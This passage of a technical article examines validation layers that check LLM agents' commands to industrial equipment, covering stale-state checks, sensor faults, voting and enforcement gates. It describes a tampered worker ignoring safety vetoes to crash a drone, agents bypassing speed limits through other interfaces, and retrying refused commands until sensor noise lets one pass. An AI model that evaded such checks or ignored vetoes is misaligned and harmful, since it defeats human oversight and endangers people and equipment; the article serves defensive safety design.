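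As D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge, the zeros are less surprising than they look. A controller that compares versions in the scan cannot execute a command whose version has changed, so these trials mainly confirm that the program works as designed. Zero failures in 1,100 trials also would not prove that the true rate is zero. The useful measurements are the length of the dangerous period and the 29% rate at which a check of current values missed interruptions under these conditions.

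### How many good commands a version refuses

The cost of a version depends on what it counts. A *global* version goes up whenever anything in the plant changes, so an unrelated sensor can invalidate a good command. The probability depends on the number of updates per second, `λ`, and the time between the layer's first look at the version and its comparison, `Δ`:

```
updates at random times:     P(false rejection) = 1 − e^(−λΔ)
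updates at regular intervals: P(false rejection) = min(1, λΔ)
```

On the server, a global version refused 12% of valid commands at 20 updates per second and 64% at 100. If the updates are regular, the 12% rate implies an interval of about 0.12 / 20 = 0.006 seconds (6 milliseconds). The formula then predicts 100 × 0.006 = 60% at the higher rate, close to the measured 64%. The formula for random updates fits less well, giving 11% and 45%.

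Because the 6 milliseconds comes from one of the results, only the other result tests the formula. The two embedded boards provide a better test, since the researchers measured the interval there directly:

| Equipment | Interval | 20 updates/s: predicted, measured | 100 updates/s: predicted, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | about 6 ms (inferred) | 12%, 12% | 60%, 64% |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 8.6 ms | 17%, 14% | 86%, 99% |
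| VisionFive 2 | 9.9 ms | 20%, 26% | 99%, 95% |

The predictions for regular updates are good enough for choosing a design but can be off by about 13 percentage points. In longer runs on the boards, the formula's predictions were usually too low, probably because the measured interval leaves out part of the actual interval.

A narrower *read-set* version avoids most of these refusals by counting only changes to the values that the command's conditions mention. It refused no valid commands in the same tests, but it can refuse valid commands when those values change constantly. When D'Agati and colleagues replayed a recording from a hydraulic rig, a command that required the pressure to stay below a threshold was refused 37% of the time, although the pressure never crossed it.

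The air handler would have the same problem. Suppose the room reading changes by a tenth of a degree every 10 seconds, and a person takes 5 seconds to confirm each command. With a read-set version, 0.1 changes per second × 5 seconds = 50% of good commands would fail because the reading had changed from, say, 25.1 to 25.2 °C.

A *predicate-truth* version goes up only when a condition changes from true to false or back. It stays the same for the move from 25.1 to 25.2 °C but goes up when the temperature rises above 27.0 °C, even if the room has cooled again by the second check. In the hydraulic test it refused no valid commands. This seems the best of the three for most plants, but the database must re-evaluate the conditions whenever a value they use changes. With 10,000 conditions, the faster of two database layouts could handle only about 11 updates per second. The check also misses any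 change still waiting in the database.

The same choice arises inside the controller. When one version covered both the line's state and three fast-changing variables, 37% of valid commands failed to run if each variable changed 20 times a second, and all failed at 100 times a second. When the version covered only the line's state, the controller rejected none of 800 commands.

Stop commands need different treatment because refusing a stop when something has changed could be worse than executing any stale command. XAIR lets its designated stops through without checking their conditions, and each stop cancels earlier commands still waiting for the same equipment. When the researchers switched off this cancellation, 483 of 660 restart commands went out after a stop, compared with none of 660 when it was on. Emergency stops use separate safety equipment and never pass through XAIR.

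### What the guarantee depends on

The version-conditional command rules out stale effects only if no component other than the controller changes the state and the version goes up with every relevant change. The copy that XAIR reads must also contain each value together with its version. The action must start in the same scan as the check, and the controller must never reuse a version number while an old command might still carry it.

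The last of these is easy to get wrong. In a further experiment with OpenPLC, a software PLC, about one in six unconditional commands ran on a paused line, while none of 180 did with either check in the scan. The version counter returned to zero after about 327 seconds and after a restart, so a command approved at version 17 could match a later version 17. This did not affect the results, because the test commands expired long before the counter reset and nobody restarted the controller, but a real installation would need a larger counter that keeps its value through restarts.

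The guarantee also covers only the state that the controller owns. If a restart depends on the line's state and on an order held in another system, the controller can check the line directly but has only a copy of the order. The guarantee is also limited to the start of an action. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, built robot tools that carry out a whole motion after a single call from an LLM. In simulation, these calls lasted 29 to 72 seconds on average, depending on the model. A check in the first scan cannot detect a person who walks up 20 seconds later.

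The XAIR experiments used only software controllers, with no physical inputs or outputs. In the OpenPLC test, the "effect" was a number written to memory. The experiments therefore support the argument about where to put the check, but they do not show how a physical PLC on a factory network would perform.

How much of this a plant needs depends mainly on how long its commands wait. D'Agati and colleagues examined a workshop's production log to see how often a machine's situation changed after a decision. Within a minute, it had changed for fewer than 1% of decisions, except those made just as a machine fell idle. Within an hour, it had changed for 5% to 43%, depending on how the workshop scheduled its decisions.

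The temperature in the air handler's room changes slowly, so taking a fresh reading just before the write would account for most of the drift. A version-conditional command is more useful for cases where a technician switches the controller to manual for maintenance. The controller itself holds the mode, which seldom changes, so if the version number increases only when the mode changes, the controller would reject very few good commands.

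## How sensor and input faults defeat a check

Reading the room temperature again just before a command takes effect helps only if the reading is right. If the sensor is off by 2 °C, the second reading contains the same error as the first. Preconditions and simulations also depend on accurate measurements.

### The ways a reading can be wrong

The table applies the common faults to the air handler's precondition, the 27.0 °C limit on room temperature for raising the setpoint.

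| Fault | What happens to the reading | Likely effect | What can notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | It stays the same whatever the room does | False acceptance if it sticks below the limit and the room warms past it | A test for readings that never change; a second sensor |
| Offset | It is wrong by a constant amount | False acceptance if low, false rejection if high | Calibration; a second sensor |
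| Gain error | It changes by too much or too little for each real degree | As for an offset, but only away from the temperature where it is exact | Calibration at two temperatures; a second sensor |
| Drift | Its offset grows slowly | No visible change at first, then as for an offset | Regular calibration; a second sensor |
| Noise | It scatters around the true value | Either mistake near the limit | A test of the scatter |
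| Spike | It jumps briefly to a wrong value | Usually no visible change, but either mistake if a command arrives at that moment | A limit on the rate of change; other sensors |
| Dropout | It does not arrive | False rejection, or false acceptance if software fills the gap with an old value | The age test |
| Delay | It arrives late | False acceptance while the room warms, false rejection while it cools | The age test, if the timestamp shows the time of measurement |
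| Replayed or forged data | Someone resends old readings or invents new ones | Usually false acceptance, if that is the attacker's aim | Signed and numbered messages; an independent sensor |
| Mislabelled data | It carries the name of a different quantity | Either mistake | Other sensors; sometimes a range test |
| Malformed message | It lacks a field or is not a usable number | False rejection if the software is strict | Tests of format, type and unit |

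Many of these faults don't change the verdict when the true value is far from the limit, such as an error of 2 °C in either direction in a room at 22 °C. Near the limit, a sensor that reads high makes the check refuse harmless commands, and someone eventually investigates the refusals. A sensor that reads low can make the check accept commands it should refuse. Because nobody complains about these false acceptances, the faults that cause them probably stay in a plant longest.

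Different faults can produce the same 2 °C error. In a room that warms by 0.2 °C a minute, a ten-minute delay is enough. A drift of 0.1 °C a month takes 20 months, and the change between consecutive readings is too small to trigger a limit on the rate of change. Calibration at a single temperature can miss a gain error. Suppose a sensor is exact at 20 °C, but its reading rises by only 0.8 °C for each real degree. A technician who tests it at 20 °C finds nothing wrong, but in a room at 27.5 °C it reads 20 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 26.0 °C, which is 1.5 °C too low.

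Sensor noise can let an agent get a refused request through by repeating it. Suppose the room is at 27.3 °C and the readings are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. About 16% of readings will be 27.0 °C or lower and pass the check, so the agent has an 82% chance of getting through within ten attempts. The ten-minute wait in the code shown earlier does not prevent this, because it counts from the last change, not the last refusal. Averaging ten readings would reduce the chance of passing to less than one in a thousand per attempt, but it would not correct an offset.

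The sensor can guard against forged data by signing its messages digitally, which shows that they came from the right device and that nobody altered them on the way. It should also number its messages, because an old message still has a valid signature when an attacker resends it. Neither measure helps if somebody points a fan at the sensor, because it will then sign a temperature that is wrong for the room.

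### A frozen sensor with fresh timestamps

The sensor described earlier, stuck at 26.2 °C, passes the 60-second age test because its timestamp records the wrong event. Suppose a gateway copies the value from the controller every few seconds and adds the time of copying. The layer can then calculate the age of the copy but not of the measurement. The value may be stuck because the sensing element has broken, the controller is repeating its last good value, or a technician typed in a fixed value during maintenance and forgot to remove it.

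If the sensor sent a counter that increased with each measurement, the layer could detect a repeated value. The counter would not reveal a broken sensing element, because the electronics would keep sampling it and increasing the count.

A flatline test marks a reading as suspect if it has not changed for, say, an hour, so it covers all three causes. But in a room with a steady temperature, a working sensor that reports in steps of 0.1 °C may give the same reading all night, and the layer would then refuse harmless commands.

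A layer can also test a sensor against the agent's own commands, since warmer supply air should eventually warm the room. How long this takes depends on the room. In Joo and Kim's slow-warming test chamber, the layer would need hours to tell a frozen sensor from a slow response.

### A margin for error

If the room is at 27.5 °C and its sensor reads 2 °C low, the layer receives 25.5 °C. Because this is below 27.0 °C, the layer lets the agent raise the setpoint, which is a false acceptance.

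The usual precaution is to allow for sensor error. If `ε` is the largest error that the engineers expect, the layer adds it to the reading, `y`:

```
accept only if y + ε ≤ 27.0
```

An allowance of 0.5 °C may cover the ordinary inaccuracy of a healthy sensor, but the command still passes here because 25.5 + 0.5 = 26.0 °C. The layer would need an allowance of more than 1.5 °C to refuse this command, and 2.0 °C to rule out every false acceptance with a sensor that reads up to 2 °C low.

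That would take away much of the agent's freedom. Even with an accurate sensor, it could no longer raise the setpoint once the room was above 25.0 °C. If the sensor read 2 °C high, the effective limit would be 23.0 °C. No fixed allowance is large enough for a stuck sensor, because its error grows as long as the room keeps warming.

### Three sensors and a vote

With three sensors, the layer can use the median reading. If one sensor reads 25.5 °C and the other two read 27.5 °C, the median is 27.5 °C and the layer correctly refuses the command. The engineers do not have to guess how large the error might be, because the median would be the same even if the faulty sensor read −40 °C.

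The vote fails when two sensors share a fault. If two read 2 °C low, the readings are 25.5, 25.5 and 27.5 °C, so the median is 25.5 °C and the command passes. A layer that discards the sensor that disagrees with the other two would discard the only correct one. Two faults in opposite directions can be harmless, since readings of 25.5, 27.5 and 29.5 °C still have the right median.

The benefit of a vote therefore depends on whether the sensors fail independently. If each of three sensors has an independent 1% chance of reading low at a given moment, the chance that at least two do so together is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%. A 0.1% chance of a common-cause fault, such as a vent that blows cold air on all three sensors or a technician who miscalibrates them all on the same day, raises the total to about 0.13%. Adding a fourth and fifth sensor in the same place would only lower it to about 0.10%,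 because the common-cause fault would affect them too.

A measurement of a different kind is less likely to share the fault. In the server room, the layer could compare the room sensor with the electricity meter, because nearly all the power that servers use becomes heat. An airflow of 1 kg/s removes about 1 kW for every degree that the room is warmer than the supply air. With that airflow and supply air at 18.0 °C, a room that is actually steady at 27.5 °C loses 9.5 kW. If the sensor reads 25.5 °C, that reading implies a loss of only 7.5 kW, and the mismatch with a meter showing 9.5 kW indicates a fault. The comparison works only while the room temperature is steady and little heat passes through the walls.

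Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults*, use the same idea for a drone with a laser scanner. Their software keeps several estimates of the drone's position, each from a different group of sensors. For each estimate, it uses a map to calculate what the scanner should detect from that position, and discards the estimate if the real scan does not match. An attacker can also create false echoes in the scan, but normally only within a sector of about 8 degrees, so the software searches for that sector and excludes it.

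### Safe in every state that fits the readings

Margins and votes are both special cases of a more general rule. The layer cannot know the true state, but it can work out which states fit the readings, provided that somebody has specified which faults to allow for. These are the *plausible states*:

```
P = all states x that, with some assumed fault, would produce these readings
accept only if the command is acceptable in every x in P
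```

If the assumption about faults is correct, the true state is somewhere in `P`, so accepting only commands that are acceptable throughout `P` rules out false acceptances. A more lenient rule can't rule them out, because it would accept some command that is unacceptable in at least one plausible state, and the plant might be in that state and produce the same readings.

If a sensor reads `y` with an error of at most `ε`, the plausible temperatures run from `y − ε` to `y + ε`. The highest must be at most 27.0 °C, which gives the margin rule. With several sensors, the plausible temperatures depend on how many sensors may be faulty. The next table uses the case where the median failed, with readings of 25.5, 25.5 and 27.5 °C in a room at 27.5 °C. For simplicity, it treats healthy sensors as exact.

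| Assumption | Plausible temperatures | Verdict on raising the setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| At most one sensor is faulty | 25.5 °C | Accept, wrongly |
| At most two are faulty | 25.5 or 27.5 °C | Refuse |
| All three may be faulty | Any | Refuse |

Allowing for two faulty sensors means using the highest of the three readings. This prevents the false acceptance, but one sensor that reads high can then block the agent from raising the setpoint in a cool room. If all three sensors may be faulty, the agent can never raise it. The rule provides no way to tell which assumption is right, and a wrong one removes the guarantee.

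Sometimes the readings contradict the assumption that at most one sensor is faulty. If the sensors read 25, 27 and 29 °C, no two agree, so no temperature is plausible and `P` is empty. A carelessly written layer would then accept every command, because in logic a condition on every member of an empty set counts as true, and Python's `all()` function accordingly returns True for an empty list. The layer needs a separate rule to refuse commands when `P` is empty.

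### The rule for a system in motion

A safety filter has to apply the same rule at every step while the system moves. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, `h(x)`, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the room, `h` could be 27.0 minus the temperature. The filter allows a control input only if `h` does not shrink too fast:

```
h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),   with γ between 0 and 1
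```

With `γ` = 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth per step. A room at 25.5 °C has a margin of 1.5 °C and may warm by 0.3 °C, while a room at 26.8 °C may warm by only 0.04 °C. The temperature can keep approaching the limit without crossing it.

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, extend this condition to false readings. An attacker who knows everything about the system controls up to `s` of its `p` sensors and can make them report any value. The controller knows the number `s` but not which sensors are affected. If an input `u` takes the system from state `x` to `Ax + Bu`, the filter requires

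```
h(Ax + Bu) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(x)   for every plausible state x
```

If the room might be at 25.5 or 26.8 °C, the input has to satisfy the condition at both temperatures, and the warmer one sets the limit. The result also covers ordinary sensor failures, because the attacker could produce any reading that a broken sensor could.

The proof assumes a known linear model, noise-free healthy sensors, and a set of bad sensors that stays the same throughout. The number of plausible states depends on redundancy. If the readings over several steps would still determine the state without any `2s` of the sensors, only the true state is plausible. For a single temperature and one bad sensor, this requires three sensors, as the median does. If the readings would determine the state without any `s` sensors, but not without any `2s`, a finite number of candidates may remain. With less redundancy, there may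 be infinitely many.

### What the guarantee costs

A guarantee made before the system takes any readings can cover only quantities that an attacker cannot obscure. In Tan and colleagues' example, a vehicle on a flat surface has eight sensors, two for each of its two position coordinates and two for its speed in each direction. If the two sensors for one coordinate disagree, the other sensors cannot show which is right. Speed is easier to verify because it can also be calculated from successive positions. The advance guarantee against a single bad sensor therefore covers limits on speed but not limits on position, such as those that keep the vehicle from hitting a wall.

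Once the vehicle has collected readings, the filter can protect its position as well. In a simulation with three of the eight sensors under attack, four time steps of data left four plausible states. The filter could not identify the real one, but it kept the vehicle inside a permitted square for all four. This reduces the space the vehicle can use. If one plausible state puts it a metre to the right of its real position, it has to stop a metre short of the right-hand wall. The method works only as long as at least one input satisfies the condition for all the plausible states at once.

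Finding the candidates takes computing time too, because the software tries every group of sensors that might be healthy. With 11 sensors and five bad ones, there are 462 such groups. A follow-up paper, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025), avoids this search. Its method splits the system's motion into separate parts, takes the worst plausible value for each part and adds these values together, even if the combination could never occur. This is faster and still safe, but it departs further from the input the operator or agent wanted.

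The follow-up also shows when a majority vote picks the wrong state. In one simulated system, five of the 11 sensors were bad, and at least nine sensors could see each part of the motion. If only nine can see a part, and all five bad sensors are among them and report the same false value, they outnumber the four good ones. The researchers' method therefore keeps every value with at least four votes, which always includes the true one.

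The method in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) allows for noise and nonlinear motion but requires a list of possible fault patterns in advance. For each pattern, the software estimates the robot's state without the suspect sensors, then looks for an input that is safe under all the estimates. Such an input may not exist. For example, if one estimate puts an obstacle just to the left and another just to the right, steering either way looks dangerous. The software then drops estimates that conflict with a further estimate made without either group of suspect sensors. If there is still no usable input, it drops the patterns that fit the readings worst until it finds one.

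In a simulation with one false position signal, this method steered a robot around a pedestrian, whereas a filter that ignored sensor faults let the robot hit the pedestrian. However, dropping a fault pattern means assuming, perhaps wrongly, that the fault is absent, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and with suitable thresholds for dropping patterns. A validation layer has less need to make such assumptions because it can refuse any rise in the setpoint that is not safe in every plausible state.

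### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 pitched down twice while flying from Singapore to Perth. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, three units that processed their data and three primary flight control computers, but a fault in one of the units was still able to cause the pitch-downs. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how this happened.

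The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when unit 1 began to mix brief wrong values, or spikes, with its correct data. Two minutes later the nose dropped so sharply that almost everyone not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, milder drop came less than three minutes later. According to the ATSB, at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

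Like MCAS on the 737 MAX, the A330's computers push the nose down when the angle of attack is too high, so a false high reading is dangerous. For most quantities, the computers used the median of three values. Airbus avoided the median for angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage and can both be wrong when the aircraft slips sideways. The median would then be wrong even if sensor 1, on the left, was correct. In December 1991, during a test flight of the related A340, an earlier version of the software had rejected the correct unit because the other two were temporarily wrong.

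Airbus redesigned the software after that flight. The new filter used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these protections:

- If either sensor differed too much from the median of all three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a unit differed too much from the median for more than one second, the computers rejected its air data for the rest of the flight.
- In normal operation, the value that the computers used could change only gradually.

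The filter could handle sudden steps, steadily growing errors and single spikes. On Flight 72 it removed almost all of the many spikes. The first drop happened because two of them came 1.2 seconds apart:

1. A spike from unit 1 started the 1.2-second hold. It lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
2. During the hold, the computers used the earlier value of 2.3°, which was correct.
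3. When the hold ended, they took one new sample from sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with the median or limiting its change.
4. A second spike was present at that moment. In Airbus's reconstruction it was 50.6°, and the average of 50.6° and 2.3° is about 26°.
5. The computers responded to the apparent 26° by moving the elevators 10° in the nose-down direction. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

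The filter took the new sample after 1.2 seconds because Airbus considered that the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. But the computers already had enough information to reject the spike. One unit read 50.6° and the other two read about 2.3°, so if at most one unit was faulty, the only plausible angle was about 2.3°. The computers compared the three values 25 times a second, but the filter did not use that comparison when it took the new sample.

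The other safeguards did not catch the error either. The unit tested whether its outputs were in range, but the angle-of-attack spikes were within the permitted range, and the error arose after the test. The unit's processor had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, though the ATSB could not establish why. Separate teams had written the software for the two channels of each flight control computer, but both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw. After the first drop, the fault made computer 1 give up control of the elevators to computer 2, which used the same filter and commanded the second drop.

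Airbus had listed this kind of uncontrollable pitch-down as a hazard in its safety assessment. The only cause it identified was two units sending wrong data at once, with an estimated probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. The engineers had considered spikes and concluded that no single unit's failure could defeat the filter. In their experience, a flight had very few spikes, if any, and the unit manufacturer's analysis did not mention repeated spikes.

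Apart from this flight, the flaw had no known effect in more than 28 million flight hours. The same unit had produced spikes for half an hour in September 2006 with no reported effect on the flight path, presumably because no two spikes had the spacing that triggers the flaw. A filter that has handled a fault once may fail when the same fault returns with different timing.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews how to switch off an affected unit. When another Qantas A330 developed the same fault that December, its pilots switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software. The new version still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it makes additional comparisons between all three values and rejects a unit whose readings oscillate. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009. According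 to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the change is meant to stop incorrect data from any one unit from affecting the result. Airbus also changed how the computers process several other quantities.

A programmer could easily build the same flaw into the air handler's layer. Suppose the layer ignores any room reading that jumps by more than 1 °C, keeps the previous value for 60 seconds and then uses the next reading. In a room at 27.5 °C, two brief low readings a minute apart would let a rise in the setpoint through. The aircraft's computers needed a new angle as soon as the hold ended, but the layer can reject every increase until several consecutive readings agree with each other and with a second sensor.

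## Enforcing the verdict, and what to do when a command is refused

A correct refusal does not protect the equipment if the command can still reach it. In the weakest design, the checker returns its verdict to the program that proposed the command and relies on that program to withhold the command if it is refused.

### A veto that a faulty program could ignore

In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) tested this design on simulated drones running the PX4 autopilot. A "worker" program turned tasks into flight commands, and a safety board vetoed them when the drone's own sensors showed an obstacle too close. The programs exchanged messages through ROS 2, a common framework for robot software. In the first version, the worker received the veto and had to stop the drone itself. In the second, an independent gate between the worker and the autopilot forwarded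 only commands the board had approved.

The researchers then swapped in a tampered worker that flew the drone at a building and ignored vetoes. In the first version, the drone hit the building in all ten runs, at almost 5 m/s, and about 18 unsafe commands per run reached the autopilot. With the independent gate, no unsafe command reached the autopilot in ten runs, and the drone stopped about 6 m short of the building each time. The board and its rules were the same in both versions, so the difference clearly came from the gate, which prevented the worker from bypassing the veto. Ten runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 28% with the gate.

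When the worker was honest and a forged task sent the drone towards a building, both versions prevented a collision in all ten runs, so a test with an honest worker would not have revealed the flaw.

A veto must also come early enough. By default, the board acted at 1.5 m from an obstacle, but a drone flying at 5 m/s needs about 4 m to stop, so the researchers set the threshold to 10 m for these runs.

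### What has to be separate

A proposer can often reach the equipment by more routes than the designers planned for. *ROSClaw* (2026), which connects LLM agents to robots, limits the speed in ordinary movement commands. An agent could bypass that limit by using a second movement channel, calling another service or rewriting a parameter, so ROSClaw also blocks every interface that is not on an approved list.

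Withholding the credentials is a stronger safeguard than listing the routes. In *Autonomy in Check*, Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built a validation layer, called a governor, for security settings on a small network. The governor signs each command it approves. A separate program, the only one with write access, checks the signature and makes the change.

Human approval needs the same enforcement. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) measured common agent software frameworks and found that they do not reliably withhold an action while a person reviews it. The paper's own gate blocks the action if the person cancels or rejects it, or does not answer in time.

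For the air handler, the parts to separate are these:

| Shared part | What one fault can do | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A crash in the agent's program also stops the checks | Run the layer as its own program, preferably on its own computer |
| Write access | The agent changes the setpoint directly | Give only the layer the controller's password |
| Room sensor | One false reading misleads both the layer and the interlock | Give the interlock its own sensor |
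| Clock | Old readings look fresh, or fresh ones look old | Use a timer that the agent cannot set |
| Power | One failure stops the layer and its fallback | Put the fallback in the controller, on another supply |

The safety board's clock is easy to overlook. When Borghoff and colleagues held it at zero, the board could not determine how old its readings were and grounded a healthy drone in all ten runs. In a bench test, they froze the clock at a plausible time and then stopped the sensor data. The board never detected the loss and kept using the last readings.

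The drone gate was independent only in software. The worker, board and gate all ran on one computer, so a failure of that computer could have disabled all three. Borghoff and colleagues say only separate hardware can test physical independence.

Duplicate hardware helps against random faults. Suppose two computers run the same checks and both must approve a command. If independent hardware errors make each one wrongly accept 1% of bad commands, the pair accepts only 0.01% of them. If each also wrongly refuses 1% of good commands, the pair refuses about 2% of them. Duplication does not protect against a mistake in the rules that both computers share, like the flawed filter on Qantas Flight 72.

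*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes fault-tolerant systems from fail-safe ones. A fault-tolerant system keeps its protection working after a part fails. A fail-safe system ends the hazardous operation when it can no longer guarantee protection. The paper also warns that a failed safeguard can go unnoticed until a second event needs it, so a spare needs regular tests.

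### Five responses to a bad command

Once the gate has stopped a command, something still has to determine what the equipment does next.

Refusing a command is the simplest response, but it is the wrong one when the requested change is in the right direction and only too large. If the server room is overheating and the agent asks to lower the setpoint by 0.8 °C, refusing the command because it exceeds the 0.5 °C step limit leaves the room with no extra cooling.

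Clamping would give the room 0.5 °C of that, but it also turns mistakes into valid commands. If the agent writes 65, meaning 65 °F (about 18 °C), a range check refuses the command, whereas clamping changes it to 24.0 °C, the warmest air permitted. Clamping values separately can also break a limit on their total. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, study software that divides a link's capacity between queues of data. Suppose the link carries 10 units, queue `a` needs at least 5 and queue `b` at least 3, and the proposer asks for 2 and 9. Raising `a` to its minimum gives 5 and 9, a total of 14 units, which is more than the link can carry.

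Repair looks for the nearest command that satisfies all the limits together:

```
minimise    (a − 2)² + (b − 9)²
subject to  a ≥ 5,  b ≥ 3,  a + b ≤ 10
```

The answer is 5 and 5. In the researchers' simulations with delayed measurements, simple clipping let queues exceed their thresholds earlier and for longer than repair did.

However, the nearest permitted command may not be what anyone wanted. In *AuthGuard-R*, which checks robot commands against a signed mission, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) insist that software must never replace an unknown object with the nearest known one. A robot that cannot find the right medicine should not fetch the bottle beside it. Repair can also remove the part of a plan that made the rest safe. Suppose the air handler's agent proposes faster fans and warmer air together. If the layer deletes the fan command because the agent may not control the fans, the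 room gets only the warmer air.

When the command is a setpoint, refusing it has the same effect as holding the last accepted value. The two differ for a robot's speed command, because holding the last value keeps the robot driving. Even for setpoints, the last accepted value may be poor, as Rosenthal (2026) found on a simulated distillation column in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*. An LLM proposed purity targets every five minutes, and a gate simulated the next 30 minutes under each proposal. If the simulation broke a limit, the gate kept the last accepted target.

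After a rise in the feed flow, the model sometimes treated the disturbed purity as the new target and followed it away from the specification. The gate passed the first steps because each looked stable for 30 minutes. By the time it refused a step, the value it held had already drifted. The gate still reduced the median accumulated error at the worst-affected operating point from 6.40 to 0.49, but none of the runs that Rosenthal examined returned to within a narrow band of the specification inside the hour. Adding one instruction to the prompt removed the cause of the drift, which fell from six of ten ungated runs to none.

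The last response is to switch to a rule-based fallback. For robots, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of steps: brake, back up to the last state that offered an acceptable action, plan again, and finally ask a person to take over. It also recommends that designers report how often the robot uses each step, since a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly is useless.

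A fallback is the wrong choice if it relies on the sensor that caused the problem, or if many machines use it at once. Suppose the air handler falls back to 16.0 °C whenever it loses the room reading. That protects one room, but if a network fault cuts off all 40 air handlers on the shared chilled-water plant, they will all call for full cooling at the same time.

### Is refusing always safe?

Designers often treat refusal as the response that can do no harm. The argument for this has four premises:

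1. A refusal leaves the plant as it was.
2. The plant was acceptable as it was.
3. If that changes, something other than the agent will protect it.
4. The refused command was not itself the protection.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a mathematical theory of safety checks for agents that use software tools, assumes a version of the first premise. Its "no-op", the action of doing nothing, has no effect and leaves the safety state unchanged. That suits an agent that sends messages, because not sending a message changes nothing. But a plant keeps changing even when nobody sends a command, and most of the faults in *OperAItor* stop the plant if nobody acts.

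The second premise is false whenever the command was a response to a problem. It is also false for Rosenthal's column, where refusing the command kept a target that was already wrong.

Interlocks and operators supply the protection in the third premise if they work and if their response suits the situation. A protective response also changes the plant, and if the plant is in the wrong state, that change can be a step towards an accident. *Safety Graph* (2026) models an attacker who starts in a plant's office network and wants to rupture a reactor. An automated planner found no route to a rupture when the model contained only attacks and equipment faults, but it found one after the researchers added the plant's safety responses.

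The fourth premise is false for a stop command, which must not wait for approval. ROSClaw has an emergency stop that works regardless of the agent. Chepuri and Srivastava's design *fails closed*, which means it refuses ordinary actions when a signature is invalid, the state is stale or a check crashes, and never executes the raw command as a fallback. But it allows a short list of pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or calling for help.

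Each exception needs its own conditions. In an early trial of AuthGuard-R, the rules let a robot return to base but omitted the condition that its battery be low, so the gate accepted a return it should have refused. The researchers then added the condition. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but not for the fans in a server room.

The governor of Ahmad and colleagues has a subtler version of this problem. It ranks actions by impact, from monitoring (0) through rolling back a change (1), limiting traffic (2) and escalating to closer inspection (3) to isolating a device (4). It permits an action only if its rank does not exceed

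```
limit = max(1, 4 × severity × c)
```

Severity runs from 0 to 1. The factor `c` is 1 while uncertainty is at most 0.5, then falls steadily to 0 as uncertainty rises to 1. This allows only mild actions when evidence is weak, which guards against overreaction but also lets an attacker who can disrupt the measurements block the strongest defence. In one trial, the researchers hid the reports from two of three devices, and uncertainty rose to 0.6. At that level `c` is 0.8, so the limit cannot exceed 3.2 and the governor refuses to isolate anything, however severe the attack.

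For the air handler, the argument for refusing a command holds only when the command raises the setpoint. Refusing a warmer setpoint usually wastes some energy, but refusing a cooler one can let the room overheat.

### How often two layers intervened

Ahmad and colleagues ran their governor on a Raspberry Pi connected to three small devices that sent alarms and routine data. In a half-hour run without attacks, the proposer, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, made 473 decisions:

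| What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|
| No usable command, mostly prose or malformed text | 422 |
| Refused: invalid command or parameter | 19 |
| Refused: would restrict protected alarm traffic | 5 |
| Refused: too drastic for the evidence | 14 |
| Accepted | 13 |

Only 51 decisions reached the governor, and it refused 38 of them. These figures reflect a weak model's trouble with formats more than dangerous intentions or the behavior of stronger models. The five attempts to restrict alarm traffic are the best evidence that the governor was useful. The alarms arrived regularly in all four half-hour comparison runs, including one where a rule-based proposer worked without the governor, so the study does not show that the governor kept the service running.

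*Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner* (Pandey and Küpper, 2026) reports a test with the guardrail switched off to see what it had been preventing. The LLM reads activity counts from the core of a 5G phone network, names the situation and chooses which of four small programs, called handlers, should deal with it. Each situation permits only certain handlers. When these rules were in the prompt but not enforced, two models broke them in 13 of 44 standard calls.

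None of the 24 calls with deliberately extreme inputs broke a rule. The researchers suggest that the models treated extreme inputs as abnormal and chose few handlers or none, while borderline cases led them to choose too many. On live data, one in 20 calls broke a rule.

All 13 plans used valid names in a forbidden combination. Because the output format checked each field separately, it would have caught none of them. A format that lists the permitted handlers for each situation rules out such errors. Deleting the forbidden handlers gave the researchers' preferred choice in eight of the 13 cases, compared with five for a fallback that switches on every handler the current mode allows. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

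With the guardrail on, all 33 live plans from the model passed without repair. The fallback ran once, because a password for the model's service was missing. So a layer that seldom intervenes may still be needed, and it will sometimes handle failures unrelated to bad proposals.

### Limits on trying again

When Ahmad and colleagues' governor refuses a command, it reports which rule the command broke and, where it can, suggests a milder action. An agent still needs a limit on retries, because if it keeps resubmitting a bad command, a noisy sensor reading may eventually let the command through.

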